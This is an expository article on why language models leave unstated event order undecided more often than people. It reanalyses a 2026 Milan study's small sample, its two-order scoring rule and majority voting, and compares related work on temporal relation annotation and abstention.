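# Why language models leave unstated event order undecided more often than people, and whether that caution is general

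## Events, unstated order and abstention

Writers rarely state the order of all the events they report. For example, most people who read "Cameron decided to have a barbecue and gathered her friends together" infer that Cameron has the idea, calls her friends, and then they all eat. Hardly any of that order is stated. No word such as "then" links the deciding to the gathering, and the barbecue is only a plan, which Cameron could still have cancelled. Readers infer the rest from what they know about barbecues, mainly that guests have to arrive before the party can start.

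Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also fill such gaps, but they seem to do so less readily than people. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) gave two models and about 280 people pairs of events like these, and the models answered "no clear relation" much more often. This could reflect caution, inability or something about the test, depending partly on what counts as an event, which answers were offered, and what it means to decline to answer.

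### Events, states and relations

An event is something that happens, whether it takes an instant or a whole weekend. A state is a condition that holds for a while. In an example text that De Santis and colleagues gave their models, Jesse pet-sits for Addison and walks Addison's dog. Walking the dog is an event, and Addison's trust in Jesse is a state. Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2019), however, count states as events in *Dense Temporal Annotation on a Timeline*. The distinction makes little difference to questions of order, since events and states both have a place in time.

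A temporal relation is how two events or states stand in time, for example one before the other or both at once. A story with *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of events, so one with twenty events has 190 relations, and no writer states them all. Rogers and colleagues argue that readers don't work them all out either, but build a good-enough picture of the story, fill the most obvious gaps with general knowledge, and leave the rest alone. So a researcher who picks a pair at random and asks which came first may be asking about an order that nobody, including the writer, had considered.

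### The answers on offer

The list of permitted answers affects how often anyone says "can't tell".

De Santis and colleagues used four answers: before, after, while and none. "None" meant that the text supports no defined relation between the two events. Their instructions to the models include the Cameron sentence as a worked example, which places hosting the barbecue *after* the gathering of friends. The sentence mentions the barbecue first, so word order alone would not give that answer. "While" is broad enough in the same instructions to cover Jesse's pet-sitting and the dog walk, although the pet-sitting presumably lasted longer.

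Researchers who label collections of text by hand usually call the undecided answer "vague". In *An Annotation Framework for Dense Event Ordering*, Cassidy, McDowell and colleagues (2014) labelled the time relation between every pair of events, dates or times in the same or neighbouring sentences of 36 news documents. Their collection, TimeBank-Dense, uses six labels: before, after, includes, is included, simultaneous and vague. Annotators were to choose a definite relation if they were 80% confident that the writer meant readers to infer it. They labelled 46% of the 12,715 relations vague.

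Both annotators chose "vague" in only 28% of the cases labeled "vague". In 55%, only one did. In the remaining 17%, the two chose definite relations that contradicted each other, and the rules converted the disagreement to "vague". The label therefore sometimes reflects disagreement between two fairly confident annotators rather than shared doubt.

Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, tried to define the vague label more precisely with two yes-or-no questions. Could A have started before B? Could B have started before A? Two yeses make the pair vague, two noes make it simultaneous, and one of each gives the order. They asked only about starting points because crowd workers matched the experts on 67% of questions about starts but 37% of questions about ends. Their corpus shares 1,783 relations with the older TimeBank-Dense, which covers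 the same articles but used a different question and different annotators. TimeBank-Dense labels 800 of these relations vague, and the newer corpus labels 312 vague.

The finest set in common use is James Allen's interval algebra (1983). It treats each event as an interval with a start and an end, and its 13 relations cover every possible arrangement of two intervals. Six relations and their converses make twelve, and the thirteenth is "equal". If A runs from *s*₁ to *e*₁ and B from *s*₂ to *e*₂, then A is *before* B when *e*₁ < *s*₂, leaving a gap between them. A *meets* B when *e*₁ = *s*₂. A *overlaps* B when *s*₁ < *s*₂ < *e*₁ < *e*₂, as when rain begins before a match and stops at half-time. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) asked five models to fill in a complete grid of these relations for each of 360 narratives. None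 of the 13 relations means "can't tell", so a model that couldn't determine a relation had to guess or break the format.

### Unsaid order and open order

An explicit cue, such as a date or a connective like "before" or "after", fixes the order of events, while an implicit cue only suggests it. Implicit cues include order of mention, tense and verb aspect, which presents an action as under way or complete. In one of the passages that Rogers and colleagues made up for illustration, Mary goes to a coffee shop and finds John there, and "he was working". The verb form implies that John had started before Mary saw him, but not how long before. In the barbecue sentence, the implicit cue is knowledge of how things usually go.

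Implicit cues to event order, such as order of mention, can mislead. In 24% of the before-and-after pairs that Sakhawat and colleagues annotated, the later event appears first in the narrative.

Another passage from Rogers and colleagues separates an order that is open from one that is unstated but can be inferred. John comes back to Boston. Later he buys a ticket, has a coffee and heads to the cinema, and we learn that he had already read the book. Nothing in the text or in common knowledge settles whether he read it before or after coming back to Boston, so "None" is the right answer to that question. The writer also doesn't say whether he read it before buying the ticket, but he almost certainly did, because reading a book takes longer than getting to a cinema. Answering "None" there looks more like a failure to think the matter through.

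People disagree about where the boundary lies. Rogers and colleagues found that whether to take that extra step about reading times was a big source of disagreement between the expert annotators, and that training did not reliably stop them from taking it. Cassidy and colleagues describe a similar split over a news item in which firefighters ordered the evacuation of nearby homes and said they would monitor the ground. Both annotators thought it was unclear whether the evacuation order or the statement came first, but they disagreed about the evacuation and the monitoring. One chose "vague", while the other thought the evacuation happened during a longer period of monitoring.

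Some pairs of events are hard to order because one of the events may never have happened. Ning and colleagues give the example of Serbian police who tried to restore order in a region where at least 51 people died in clashes. One can argue that order was restored before the deaths or after them, because restoring it was an aim that may not have been achieved. Ning and colleagues therefore put intentions and opinions on a separate time axis and do not compare them with events on the main one.

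Cameron's barbecue is also an intention, so under that scheme nobody would have to say whether it came before or after the gathering of friends. The rules of Cassidy and colleagues treat expected and hypothetical events as if they had taken place, which would give the pair an order, and De Santis and colleagues do order the pair in their worked example. The three groups would therefore disagree about whether the events in the opening example should be ordered at all.

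A text or question is underspecified when it does not contain enough information to fix a single answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give an example in *AbstentionBench*, a large test of whether models abstain when they should. A dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner cannot work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. More information would resolve an underspecified question, whereas a question that nobody can answer stays unanswerable however much detail one adds. The Boston question is underspecified because it could be answered if the text added that John read the book on the train home. Whether the ticket question is underspecified depends on whether general knowledge about books counts as part of the input. A researcher who allows only what is on the page will expect far more abstention than one who lets readers use that knowledge.

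### Abstention and its lookalikes

Abstaining means declining to choose a substantive answer because the evidence does not support one. In event ordering, that means selecting "none" or "vague". In open conversation, it may mean saying "I don't know". Refusals, hedges and missing output can all look like abstention in a table of results.

A model that refuses because of policy or potential harm may be perfectly able to answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this "safety refusal" and distinguishes it from "epistemic abstention", which comes from uncertainty, insufficient evidence or a false premise in the question. The wording of a reply does not always show which of the two it is. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 models' refusals of harmful requests by the reason given. Ethical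 reasons made up 70%, but 23% of the refusals gave no reason. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests. Abstention rates from papers with different definitions are therefore hard to compare. Questions about everyday topics such as barbecues and cinema tickets should provoke few safety refusals.

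Hedged replies are harder to classify. Suppose a model, asked which way a ball rolls, replies "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left." *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with physics questions about videos, counts that as an answer, but counts "neither" in reply to a two-way question as abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues include expressions of uncertainty and caveats in their definition of abstention, so the same hedged reply might count as abstaining. Wen and colleagues have a middle category, partial abstention, for replies that both answer and abstain. Lim and colleagues had a grading model record separately whether a reply abstains and whether it attempts an answer, so a mixed reply can count as both. This seems the best of these methods because it keeps both pieces of information.

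Multiple-choice questions with a fixed list of answers don't allow hedging. A model that leans 70 to 30 towards "before" has to choose either "before" or "none". In conversation it might have said "probably before", which many graders would accept as an answer. Some apparent abstentions on multiple-choice questions could therefore be cases where the model would have given a hedged answer if the format had allowed it.

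Answers can also be missing because the output is unusable. In the grids that Sakhawat and colleagues collected, models often wrote a row with one symbol too many or too few, and the main scoring rule discarded the whole row. The best model had usable answers for 60% of the pairs. A more lenient program raised that to 84% on the same output. Most of the blanks it recovered came from miscounting, not doubt. In Li and colleagues' refusal data, a safety filter blocked 2% of requests, which produced only an error message.

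Human annotators also leave pairs unlabelled. In the original TimeBank, the news corpus behind TimeBank-Dense, they labelled only the relations they thought important. Cassidy and colleagues point out that a pair may be unlabelled because the annotator saw no relation or because the annotator never looked for one. They give the example of a sentence reporting that police had confirmed the identity of a body that lay along a highway in San Juan. All six relations in the sentence are clear, but TimeBank has labels for only three.

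### Abstention rate and conservatism

The abstention rate is the share of items on which a model or person abstains. It depends on how invalid answers are counted. Suppose a model handles 100 pairs, giving a definite order for 60, "none" for 30 and an invalid answer for 10. Lim and colleagues keep invalid answers in the total but don't count them as abstentions, which gives a rate of 30%. Excluding them from the total would raise the rate to 33%, and counting them as "none" would raise it to 40%.

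These figures don't measure whether the model was right to abstain. Over-abstention means abstaining on items that have a supportable answer, and measuring it requires an answer key. Kirichenko and colleagues measure recall, the proportion of unanswerable items on which the model abstains, and precision, the proportion of its abstentions that were appropriate. A model that answers "none" to everything has perfect recall, but its precision is poor unless most of the items are unanswerable.

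Conservatism is a tendency to require more evidence than a comparison group does before accepting an inference or giving an answer. The comparison can be with people, as when De Santis and colleagues call their models more conservative than humans. It can also be with the correct answer: Wen and colleagues describe models that became "more conservative" after extra training, in the sense that they wrongly declined more questions. These two yardsticks can disagree. If people read too much into a text, a model may be more conservative than they are and also right. The choice of people matters too. A model that left a third of all pairs undecided would look timid beside a crowd that nearly always picks an order, and rather bold beside TimeBank-Dense, with its 46% vague. (The texts and pairs differ, so this illustrates the point and measures nothing.)

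A high abstention rate alone does not establish conservatism. A model that cannot work out the order will answer "none", and so will a model that has worked it out but answers only when nearly certain. Only the second has a high threshold, the level of confidence above which a model answers instead of abstaining. Telling the two apart requires knowing the model's confidence and its calibration, which is how well that confidence matches how often it is right. People's thresholds are no easier to determine. Cassidy and colleagues set an 80% threshold in their instructions, and the annotators still argued about what being 80% certain meant.

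## The experiment that found the gap

De Santis and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano mainly wanted to compare how much unstated information language models and people infer from a text. Event order was a side question. A model had to extract what the text implied, check its own inferences, and then put everything in order. The finding about "no clear relation" comes from that last step, so it rests on a small part of the experiment.

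### From texts to pairs

The experiment used 30 short English texts. Fifteen came from SocialIQA, a collection about everyday social situations. One of them reads "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study." The other fifteen came from COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of everyday cause and effect. The COPA texts are shorter and drier, such as "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." The models tested were Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI.

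Each model first rewrote a text as triplets, which are statements of the form (subject, relationship, object). The first half of the sentence about Jesse becomes (Jesse, hasToDo, homework). The triplets covered both what the text stated and what it implied. The model then discarded any implied triplets it judged unsupported, and the rest went on to the temporal stage.

In that stage, the model first tags each triplet as an event or a state. It then notes any fixed time given in the text, such as "next Wednesday". Finally, it labels each pair of triplets "before", "after", "while" or "none". Triplets are always in the present tense and leave out timing, so the model has to go back to the original text for clues such as tense.

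In the pet-sitting example from the instructions, three events make three pairs. Coming to the house is labeled *before* walking the dog, and the pet-sitting is labeled *while* in relation to each of them. The model has to label every pair in both directions, and the program records "none" for a pair if its two labels are inconsistent.

People then judged the same triplets and pairs in online forms. Each collection had six forms, three per model, with five texts in each, and each person filled in one form. The SocialIQA forms went to 206 student volunteers with a median age of 24, about three quarters of whom were men. The COPA forms went to 101 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who earned $3.50 to $4.50 each. Every form also contained five obviously false triplets as an attention check. De Santis and colleagues dropped anyone who failed even one, which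 removed one student and 26 workers. That left 205 students and 75 workers, or about 34 students or 12 workers per form if they were spread evenly. The answer most of them chose counted as the human answer.

### What the models and people answered

| Texts | Model | Agreement on event or state | Agreement on timing | Model chose "no clear relation" | People chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Mistral Large 2 | 94.7% | 60.0% | 33.3% (both models together) | 6.7% |
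| SocialIQA | GPT-4o mini | 86.3% | 33.3% | (included above) | (included above) |
| COPA | Mistral Large 2 | 87.7% | 45.5% | 18.2% | 0% |
| COPA | GPT-4o mini | 90.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0% |

In both collections, the models left about a third of the pairs unordered (34.8% on COPA for the two models combined), while people almost always chose an order. The human figures count only majority answers, so they leave out any minority votes for "no clear relation".

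Models and people also agreed less about timing than about anything else on the form. Part of the reason is the number of options, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Even with this correction, models agreed with people much less about when something happened than about whether a triplet described an event or a state. The kappas for telling events from states ranged from 0.72 to 0.89. For timing, Mistral Large 2 reached 0.46 on SocialIQA, and the other three values were 0.15, 0.19 and 0.19.

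People found timing hard too. When judging timing, an individual student chose the majority's answer 68.5% of the time on SocialIQA, and an individual worker did so 77.0% of the time on COPA, compared with 81.6% and 89.3% for events and states. A model was therefore unlikely to match people perfectly on timing, but GPT-4o mini's 33.3% is far below what a randomly chosen person would score.

### How few pairs there were

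About 280 people took part, but the experiment seems to have used very few pairs, which limits the comparison. Having more people only makes the human answer to each pair more certain.

De Santis and colleagues report the timing results as percentages, from which the likely counts can be worked out. The two SocialIQA agreement rates match 9 of 15 and 5 of 15, which fits one pair per text. On COPA, 50.0% and 33.3% fit 12 pairs for GPT-4o mini, while 18.2% and 45.5% fit 11 pairs for Mistral Large 2. These counts also give the combined rate of 34.8%, since 6 of 12 plus 2 of 11 makes 8 of 23.

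On this reconstruction, the models answered "no clear relation" for 10 of 30 SocialIQA pairs, and people did so for 2. On COPA, the models gave that answer for 8 of 23 pairs and people for none. The finding would then be based on 53 pairs in total.

This is a reconstruction, and twice as many pairs would fit the percentages equally well. One pair per text seems more likely, since another part of the form asked about one discarded triplet per text, and its published counts are 9 to 12 per model and collection. Asking about every pair would also have been impractical, because Mistral Large 2 typically produced nine triplets for a SocialIQA text, which makes 36 pairs.

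The models abstained on 8 of 23 COPA pairs, so their true abstention rate on such pairs could be from about 19% to 55% (the 95% confidence interval). If there were 46 pairs and the same share of abstentions, the interval would be 23% to 49%. For the SocialIQA pairs, the interval is about 19% to 51%.

The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. On COPA, the majority human answer was never "no clear relation", so only the model abstained on the six pairs that GPT-4o mini left undecided. If models and people were equally prone to abstain, the chance of all six being the model's would be about 1 in 64. On SocialIQA, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 would be between about 1 in 250 and 1 in 50, depending on whether the model also abstained on the two pairs where people did. These figures make the evidence look a little stronger than it is, because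 both models worked from the same texts and their answers are not fully independent.

Mistral Large 2 and people did not differ reliably on COPA. The model abstained on two pairs and people on none, but if each were equally likely to be the one abstaining, both abstentions would come from the model a quarter of the time. A single different answer would have changed the model's abstention rate by nine percentage points.

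It is also too early to conclude that GPT-4o mini leaves order undecided more often than Mistral Large 2. The difference between its 6 of 12 and Mistral's 2 of 11 could easily be chance. The models also answered different questions, because each ordered its own triplets, and 76% of Mistral's COPA triplets had no counterpart in GPT-4o mini's output.

### Abstaining was only part of the disagreement

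De Santis and colleagues don't spell out how often a model gave a definite answer that differed from the human one, but we can calculate it from their percentages for COPA. Every abstention by a model there counts as a disagreement, because the human answer was always definite. GPT-4o mini disagreed with people on 66.7% of pairs and abstained on 50.0%, so it must have given a different definite answer on the other 16.7%. For Mistral Large 2, the same subtraction gives about 36%, twice its abstention rate.

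The two models probably gave definite answers to 15 COPA pairs and matched people's answers on 9 of them. On SocialIQA, models and people disagreed about 16 pairs, and on 4 to 8 of those they gave conflicting definite answers.

If the models were simply being careful, they should usually have been right when they did answer. They were right on 9 of 15 pairs, or 60%, compared with 77% for individual workers. But 15 pairs are too few to settle the question. The interval for 9 of 15 runs from about 36% to 80%, so the models may have been as accurate as a typical worker when they answered.

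### How De Santis and colleagues read it

The researchers conclude that models are "conservative when temporal relations are not explicitly stated", whereas people more readily infer order from implicit cues. Among the pairs the models had left undecided, they found several whose order a reader could infer from knowing how such events usually go, or by chaining other triplets. For example, if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. They describe recovering this structure as a key bottleneck.

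De Santis and colleagues did not measure how confident the models were, so their experiment does not show whether the models have a high threshold for deciding on an order, as "conservative" suggests, or lack the ability to work it out, as "bottleneck" suggests.

Their word "conservative" also covers a second result from the same study, in which the models rejected inferences that people accepted. That gap appeared on SocialIQA and mostly vanished on COPA, where people were stricter. The timing gap, however, was 27 percentage points on SocialIQA and 35 on COPA. With so few pairs the increase means little, but the fact that the gap did not shrink gives some reason to doubt that one tendency explains both results.

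De Santis and colleagues list several limitations: people vary in how they read implied meaning, each collection had few examples, and there were only two models. They added COPA later, with paid workers instead of students, so a difference between the two collections may be a difference between the two groups of people. For instance, the drop in the human abstention rate from 6.7% to 0% could be due to the texts, the readers, or chance, since it is a drop from two pairs to none. The comparison between models and people within each collection doesn't have this problem, since both judged the same pairs.

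### Newer models

Both models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, although a few studies are similar.

The most likely source of the finding is *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to measure how much storytelling there is in the web text used to train language models, and event order was one of their measures. Annotators read three-sentence passages with two events marked and said which had started first, that the events were simultaneous, or that it was too hard to tell. The researchers compared three newer models with the human labels overall, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B on event relations.

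On 218 pairs, the models agreed with the human labels with kappas of 0.556 and 0.539. Two human annotators reached 0.645 with each other on a set of 123 pairs. The newer models came fairly close to the human level and did better than either 2024 model had with the Milan crowd, but the tasks are too different for that to prove progress. More importantly, Johnson and colleagues report agreement but not how often each side chose "too hard to tell", so a model with a kappa of 0.55 could be abstaining too much or too little.

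Even a published rate would have been hard to interpret. They told the models to choose "too hard to tell" if the models were inferring order from position in the story or from plausibility, without explicit evidence in the text. Models that followed this instruction would abstain on cases like the barbecue because they had been told to. De Santis and colleagues gave their models the opposite hint, with a worked example that assigns an order to the barbecue case.

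*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) tests the most recent models in any of these studies. It looks at "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One of its 46 test sets contains 1,427 pairs from TimeBank-Dense, the news corpus whose annotators labelled nearly half of all relations vague. Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, scored 54.3 out of 100 on this set without any training examples, while a program trained on the corpus scored 68.6. Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the shortfall to the label "vague", which follows rules that its name doesn't convey. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft also scored below the trained program.

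Adjusting how strongly Jev favoured each label, based on 400 examples, raised its score to 60.0, which suggests that it had been using the labels in the wrong proportions. But Šuppa and Kopčan don't report whether it chose "vague" too often or too seldom. On a corpus with so many vague pairs, a model that picks an order too often would also lose points. The five models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested are also recent, but they had no "can't tell" option.

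*Beyond Pairwise* (Eirew, Bar and Dagan, 2025), an older study, is more useful for what it shows about people. Three students labelled every pair among the 15 to 18 main events in each of 30 news summaries. Only 13% of the 3,483 relations ended up as vague, even though disagreement among the three also counted as vague. So the Milan volunteers were not unusual in nearly always seeing an order. The students' task was easier in one respect, because the rules left out plans, wishes and other events that may never have happened. Eirew and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, the larger version of GPT-4o mini, did poorly on vague pairs, particularly in TimeBank-Dense and the newer corpus by Ning and colleagues. These two corpora often differ on which pairs are vague, so some of the model's errors may reflect inconsistent labels.

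Repeating the experiment properly would not be difficult, since De Santis and colleagues have published their code and newer models could label the same texts. Estimating an abstention rate of around a third to within five percentage points would take about 340 pairs, more than six times as many as the original seems to have had. Until someone does this, the gap is a finding about two models from 2024, and current models may not show it.

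### Four possible explanations

Four explanations need testing, and more than one could be true. The scoring procedure may have created some of the abstentions, since a model that answers "before" in both directions is scored as "none" even though it never chose that answer. The models may lack the ability to work out an unstated order. They may be able to work it out but have a high threshold for committing to an answer. Or they may be cautious in general, in which case they should also abstain more than people do on tasks unrelated to time.

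## How scoring turns answers into abstentions

De Santis and colleagues scored models and people differently. They counted a pair as undecided when a model's own answers about it conflicted, but they settled disagreements between people by majority vote, which usually produced a definite answer. The wording of the options and the choice of pairs may also have affected the comparison.

### Asking in both orders

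The program queries the model about each pair of events in both orders, which De Santis and colleagues describe as a safeguard against hallucination and unstable output. It keeps a relation only if one answer is "before" and the other is "after", or if both are "while".

Two questions with four possible labels each make sixteen combinations of answers. Three of them produce a relation, and the program records the other thirteen as "none". The model chose "none" twice in only one of those thirteen, once in six, and never in the remaining six. A model that picked labels at random would get an abstention rate of 81%, although it would choose "none" for only a quarter of the questions.

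Suppose a model is asked about each pair of events in both orders. In each order, it answers "none" 18% of the time and otherwise gives the right relation. If its two answers to a pair are independent, it gives a definite answer both times on 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of pairs. The program records "none" for the other 33%. That is about the rate in the Milan experiment, though this model chooses "none" only about half that often.

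Suppose a model never answers "none". It is right 85% of the time in each order, and its errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, 7.5% each. It is right both times on 0.85² = 72.3% of pairs. On another 2 × 0.075² = 1.1%, it makes two errors that happen to match, such as "while" both times. Its answers conflict on the remaining 27%, and the program records these pairs as "none". The model therefore appears to abstain on more than a quarter of pairs, though it never does.

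A real model's two answers about a pair are not independent, because the prompt lists both orders together. The prompt's worked examples also show matching labels, so a model can easily make its second answer mirror its first. The recorded rates in the two hypothetical examples would be 18% and zero if the model always did this, and 36% and 30% if it never lapsed twice on the same pair. Where a real model falls within these ranges depends on how often it contradicts itself.

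### How often models contradict themselves

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, 2023) took 224 yes-or-no questions about the order of events in a text and swapped "before" and "after" in each. A consistent model should change its answer. GPT-4 gave the same answer to both versions 31% of the time, or 27% when the prompt included a few solved examples. LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta, did so more than 99% of the time. Under the Milan rule, its answers would seem to show no order in almost any text, even though it answered every question.

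Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the same questions to GPT-4o mini, one of the two models in the Milan experiment. They count a pair of questions as inconsistent if at least one answer is wrong, which gives 82 of the 224 pairs, or 36.6%. But two wrong answers don't contradict each other. The model answered 78.8% of single questions correctly, so it gave 95 wrong answers. These were spread over 82 pairs, so 13 pairs had two wrong answers and 69 had one. GPT-4o mini therefore contradicted itself on 69 pairs, or 31%.

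The text mentions those events. On a second set of questions, about events that a story only implies, Kim and Hwang found slightly higher inconsistency, at 38.2%.

GPT-4o mini answered the two versions separately in these tests. Kim and Hwang then had the model write the flipped question, answer it, and consider that answer when answering the original. By the same arithmetic, contradictions fell to 38 of the 224 pairs, or 17%. This method is closer to the Milan setup, where the model sees both orders at once. The result suggests that GPT-4o mini contradicted itself less than 31% of the time in the Milan setup, but probably still did so sometimes.

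The grids that Sakhawat and colleagues collected also contain both orders of every pair in a single output, and they come from much newer models. Among pairs answered in both orders, the two answers contradicted each other in 0.3% of cases for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 6.4% for GPT-6-Luna, 21.3% for Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and 37.6% for Qwen3.7-Flash. With 13 relations instead of three, answers can conflict in more ways. Gemini's rate was about 15% where the right answer was "before", and 51% where one event started later than another but ended at the same moment. Even so, the two-order rule would hardly affect one current model and could badly distort the results of another.

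Gemini also had a bias that the rule would turn into abstentions. When the list of events put the later one first, Gemini ordered the pair correctly less than 40% of the time, whether or not the story also told the later event first. A model that leans towards "before" for whichever event is listed first will answer "before" in both orders. Those answers contradict each other, so the program will record "none". That is defensible, because an answer that depends on how the question lists the events isn't worth much, but it makes the bias look like caution in the results.

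The rule lets through mistakes that a model makes consistently. DeepSeek almost never contradicted itself, yet it disagreed with the answer key on a quarter of the pairs it answered. The Milan models seem to have made many such mistakes, or at least to have had firm readings that people didn't share. In the example of a model that is right 85% of the time, about 98% of the answers that pass the check are correct. On COPA, by contrast, people agreed with only about 9 of the 15 definite answers that passed. If the models had been making random mistakes, the check should have caught most of them. So the 85% example shows what the rule can do to a model's answers, but it doesn't describe these two models well.

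Sakhawat and colleagues tried repairing the contradictions instead of recording "none", using a program to find the consistent timeline closest to each model's answers. On pairs the model had actually answered, this raised accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The right answer is often hard to recover when two answers conflict, so discarding both is a sensible way to build a reliable timeline, though less so for measuring how often a model abstains.

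### A crowd outvotes its doubters

Suppose 30% of people would choose "no clear relation" for any given pair. Among 13 people, about the number of paid workers on each COPA form, that answer would get a majority only about 6% of the time. Among 34, roughly the number of students on each SocialIQA form, it would get one less than 1% of the time. The published human rate could therefore be near zero even if individual people abstained almost as often as the models.

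This assumes that a majority means more than half of the votes. De Santis and colleagues don't say whether they required that or took the most common answer. In the second case, "no clear relation" could win with 30% of the votes, as long as every other answer got fewer.

They don't report the individual votes either, but the agreement rates limit how many could have been abstentions. On COPA, individual workers chose the majority's answer 77.0% of the time, and the majority's answer was never "no clear relation". Even if every dissenter abstained, only 23% of individual answers would be abstentions. If the dissenters divided evenly among the three other options, about 8% would be. The models' combined rate was 34.8%, so majority voting may explain part of the gap on COPA but not all of it.

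On SocialIQA, students chose the majority's answer only 68.5% of the time. If agreement was similar on every pair, individual students could have abstained at most about 34% of the time. That is roughly the models' rate, so majority voting could in principle account for the whole gap. If the dissenters split evenly among the other answers, individual abstention would be nearer 14%, still twice the published 6.7%.

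The program's rule for scoring the models can also be applied to people. For each pair, it would compare the answers of two randomly chosen workers, keep an order only if they agreed on it, and otherwise record "none". If every COPA pair had split the workers 77 to 23, the two would disagree on 35% to 39% of pairs, depending on how the dissenters spread their votes. Two students would disagree on 43% to 50% of the SocialIQA pairs. Under this rule, people would look at least as cautious as the models.

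One person answering twice would presumably contradict herself less often than two people contradict each other, so two people are not a fair comparison for one model answering twice. But the comparison does show how much the result depends on how researchers handle disagreement. TimeBank-Dense labels such disagreement "vague", whereas De Santis and colleagues use the majority answer.

More generally, Lombardi and Lenci argue in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs* that many studies of implicatures, the things a speaker suggests without stating, compare models with a single "correct" interpretation and so overlook how much people differ. If 40% of readers abstain on a question about event order, a model that also abstains is behaving like a fairly ordinary reader, but a comparison with the majority label counts it as wrong.

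Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and take its most common answer. Kim and Hwang did this with GPT-4o mini, sampling 40 answers to each question. On events that the text mentions, inconsistency was 21.9% with voting, compared with 36.6% for single direct answers. On implied events, it was 42.8%, compared with 38.2%. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, and the model's errors on implied events apparently didn't vary enough for voting to help.

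### What "none" meant to each side

The models' instructions were to answer "none" if no defined relationship "can be derived from the text", while people saw the option "No clear relation". Someone who read the models' wording strictly might not use general knowledge, and so find no order in the sentence about Cameron's barbecue. This difference in wording could have raised the models' abstention rate.

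The wording shown to people may also have had an effect, but in the opposite direction. An order can be likely without being clear, so a person who thinks "probably before" has some reason to choose "No clear relation". If the word "clear" made people more hesitant, a neutral wording would have produced a larger gap between people and models.

The prompt's definition of "none" encourages abstention, but its worked examples probably discouraged it, because models often imitate the examples in a prompt. Of the eight labels in these examples, four are "while", two are "before" and two are "after", so the examples never show a pair that should stay undecided. The barbecue example even demonstrates using general knowledge to find an order.

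De Santis and colleagues did not test other wordings, so the net effect is unknown. Studies of other models suggest that it could be large. Kougia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency*, asked models about the order of pairs of events in hospital discharge summaries. Each pair had five yes-or-no questions, one for each possible relation, such as whether the first event started and ended before the second. The models had no "can't tell" option, but a pair ended up with no relation if the model didn't answer yes to any of the five.

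Models received the five questions either all in one prompt or one after another. Annotators had given a relation to each of the 27,540 pairs below, so every pair left blank is a missed relation.

| Model | No relation, five questions at once | No relation, one question at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% | 9.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.3% | 37.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.2% | 51.4% |

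GPT-3.5 looks extremely hesitant in one format and fairly decisive in the other, while Gemma shows the opposite pattern. The formats differ in more than one way, since the one-at-a-time version also began by asking whether the two events were the same. But both formats used the same text and event pairs, and the models' apparent caution still differed between them by up to 79 percentage points.

GPT-3.5's apparent decisiveness also depends on the scoring. When given one question at a time, it answered yes to more than one relation for 77% of pairs, although the relations were meant to exclude each other. Kougia and colleagues count these contradictions separately from the pairs with no relation. If they had recorded them as "none", as the Milan program does, GPT-3.5's rate of "none" in this format would have been 87% instead of 10%.

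Smaller changes to the prompt have smaller effects. Qiu and colleagues tested the LLaMA models with prompts that had labelled parts, prompts in ordinary prose, and prompts that the model only had to continue. Without solved examples, accuracy on the swapped questions typically varied between styles by less than 8 percentage points, and the main conclusions held. Kim and Hwang found that telling GPT-4o mini to reason step by step lowered its inconsistency on mentioned events from 36.6% to 29.0%, but raised it on implied events from 38.2% to 42.7%. A prompt that makes a model more consistent on stated events may therefore not help with events the model has to infer.

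All of these models except GPT-4o mini are older than the two in the Milan experiment, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a gap of about 30 percentage points measured with a single prompt is within the range that changing the format has produced.

### Where the pairs came from

Each model ordered triplets that it had extracted itself, and these can include states and facts that the text only implies. In worked examples elsewhere in the prompts, the triplets extracted from the sentence about Jesse walking Addison's dog include "Jesse likes dogs" and "the dog wants to go out". Jesse presumably liked dogs before the walk and still liked them during it.

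Both "before" and "while" are reasonable labels, because Jesse's fondness for dogs began before the walk and lasted through it. If a model answers "before" when the fondness comes first in the question and "while" when the walk comes first, neither answer is false, but the program records "none". A person who hesitates between the same two labels will pick one, and it will count as a definite answer.

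De Santis and colleagues don't say whether they included states in the pairs. The worked example for timing has only pairs of Jesse's three events, so the program may have dropped the states before pairing. But long events such as Jesse's pet-sitting raise the same problem.

People may also doubt the facts a model infers. From the COPA text about the sales associate's accusation, a model listed "girl steals" as a fact, and people marked it as wrong. If the form had asked whether the theft came before the accusation, anyone who doubted the theft would have had good reason to choose "No clear relation". Pairs like that would make people abstain more, yet "No clear relation" never won a majority on COPA.

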